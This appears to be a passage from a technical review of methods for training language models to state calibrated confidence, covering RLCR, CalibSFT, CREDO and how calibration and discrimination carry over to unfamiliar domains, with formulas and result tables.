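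Guo and colleagues also looked at which digits the model favored internally just before writing its confidence. Before training, it favored high digits for right and wrong answers alike. After training, its preference shifted toward low digits for many wrong answers, while most of its internal representations changed little. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had, which fits the earlier evidence that models have information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

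### Why models rarely learn to use low confidence

RLCR can lower ECE without making confidence follow difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it on math problems and found that ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. The model's mean confidence fell only 9.7% between two math sets while its accuracy fell 39.1%, so its ECE still depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

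Although the AUROC curve is flat, the RLCR reward improved discrimination in the final tests on eight math datasets, where average AUROC was 0.824 after training and 0.719 for the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues explain the slow learning by the narrow range of confidences that the model states before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all the values. The model adjusts a score $\eta_i$ for each value in proportion to

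$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 50% once. Stating 50% earns a higher reward (−0.25 against −0.45), but the training push toward it is only 0.002. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.05, or 25 times as large.

The formula shows why rare values spread slowly, but it doesn't prove that they can't spread. It leaves out that the training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of replies, which can give a rare value more weight.

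Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 50 replies, and each reply gets the target confidence

$$c^* = 0.5\,q_x + 0.5\,z,$$

where $q_x$ is the share of the 50 replies that are right. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right replies get 80% and its wrong ones get 30%, which average to 60%. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues select the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the selected replies but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

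| Training | Math ECE | Math AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Confidence also tracked difficulty more closely. Across the math sets, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy was 0.77 with RLCR alone, and CalibSFT raised it to 0.96. Across the general question sets, which the model hadn't trained on, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

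Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other reward-based training methods, and CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC for all four. On the general questions, CalibSFT made the five methods almost equally well calibrated, but they still differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Their ECEs ranged from 0.240 to 0.480 without CalibSFT and from 0.173 to 0.189 with it. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.622 to 0.699 without it and from 0.630 to 0.739 with it. These are all ways of training one language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompts and backbones.

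### Replacing the written number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trace some of the difficulty to writing confidence as text. A model that samples its number may state 60% on one run and 80% on the next. If the sampled number $\hat{q}$ has mean $\bar{q}$ and variance $v$, its expected squared distance from a target $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{q} - t)^2] = (\bar{q} - t)^2 + v,$$

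so the randomness adds error even when the average is right. Training also can't adjust a sampled number directly. It can only make numbers that earned a good reward more likely.

Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and analyzed its uncertainty, CREDO reads the probabilities of these tokens, $P_H$ and $P_L$, and calculates

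$$c = \frac{P_H}{P_H + P_L}.$$

This value is not random once the answer and analysis are fixed, and training can move it directly toward a target. However, it is no longer verbalized confidence, and a user needs access to token probabilities to read it.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on math, from one training run per method. In two rows, the trained model is unchanged, but its written number is replaced with an average of the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities.

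| Training | Confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | Written number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| Correctness reward | Average over digits | 71.7% | 0.170 | 0.886 |
| RLCR | Written number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| RLCR | Average over digits | 68.2% | 0.164 | 0.855 |
| Correctness reward | Separately trained classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | Two tokens | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

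Averaging over the digits raised AUROC but barely changed ECE. The written number therefore omits some of the information about errors contained in the model's probabilities, and this loss is separate from overconfidence. The classifier came fairly close to CREDO on both measures, so a developer can get much of CREDO's benefit without changing the model's training.

A continuous score also gives users more choice of cutoff. On math, RLCR's written numbers allowed 15 different cutoffs and CREDO allowed 372. Among the most confident half of the answers, 95.2% were correct with RLCR and 98.6% with CREDO, averaged over three runs.

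### Confidence in unfamiliar domains

Trained confidence often gets worse on new kinds of question, but studies differ on whether calibration or discrimination declines. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR's calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other sets, while its AUROC, which measures discrimination, was almost the same. Igoe and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over, but its discrimination didn't.

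The design of the biology test probably explains much of this. Exactly half the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that learned the right average probability in two areas also had the right one for the third. Damani and colleagues' question sets differ in difficulty, so the right average confidence differs from set to set.

A few labeled examples from a new domain can correct calibration but not discrimination. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate estimator that predicts how uncertain black-box models are. On domains outside its training data, Platt scaling with about 100 labeled examples lowered the estimator's ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but its AUROC remained lower than on familiar domains.

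Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In Fan and colleagues' tests of RLCR, training on code instead of math raised ECE on math from 0.159 to 0.170, while training on math instead of code raised ECE on code from 0.075 to 0.228.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) suggests why discrimination is hard to transfer. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the right option. They read this prediction from the models' activations, using a linear probe trained at the same time, rather than from written output. On topics held out from training, the prediction's correlation with the true probability was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated in words before this training.

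They then compared the prediction with the model's consistency, which measures how strongly its probability is concentrated on a few options. For $M$ options and a probability distribution with entropy $H$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88, even though it gives the right answer only 1%.

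On questions close to the training data, the prediction followed accuracy more closely than consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on new arithmetic questions, the prediction had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On more distant questions, the prediction followed consistency more closely. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. Later in training, they learned to predict their accuracy, but only for questions like those they had trained on.

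These small models answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models may learn something different. But if they learn the same thing, a model trained on one subject will still give high confidence to mistakes it makes consistently in another, and sampling more replies won't reveal those mistakes.
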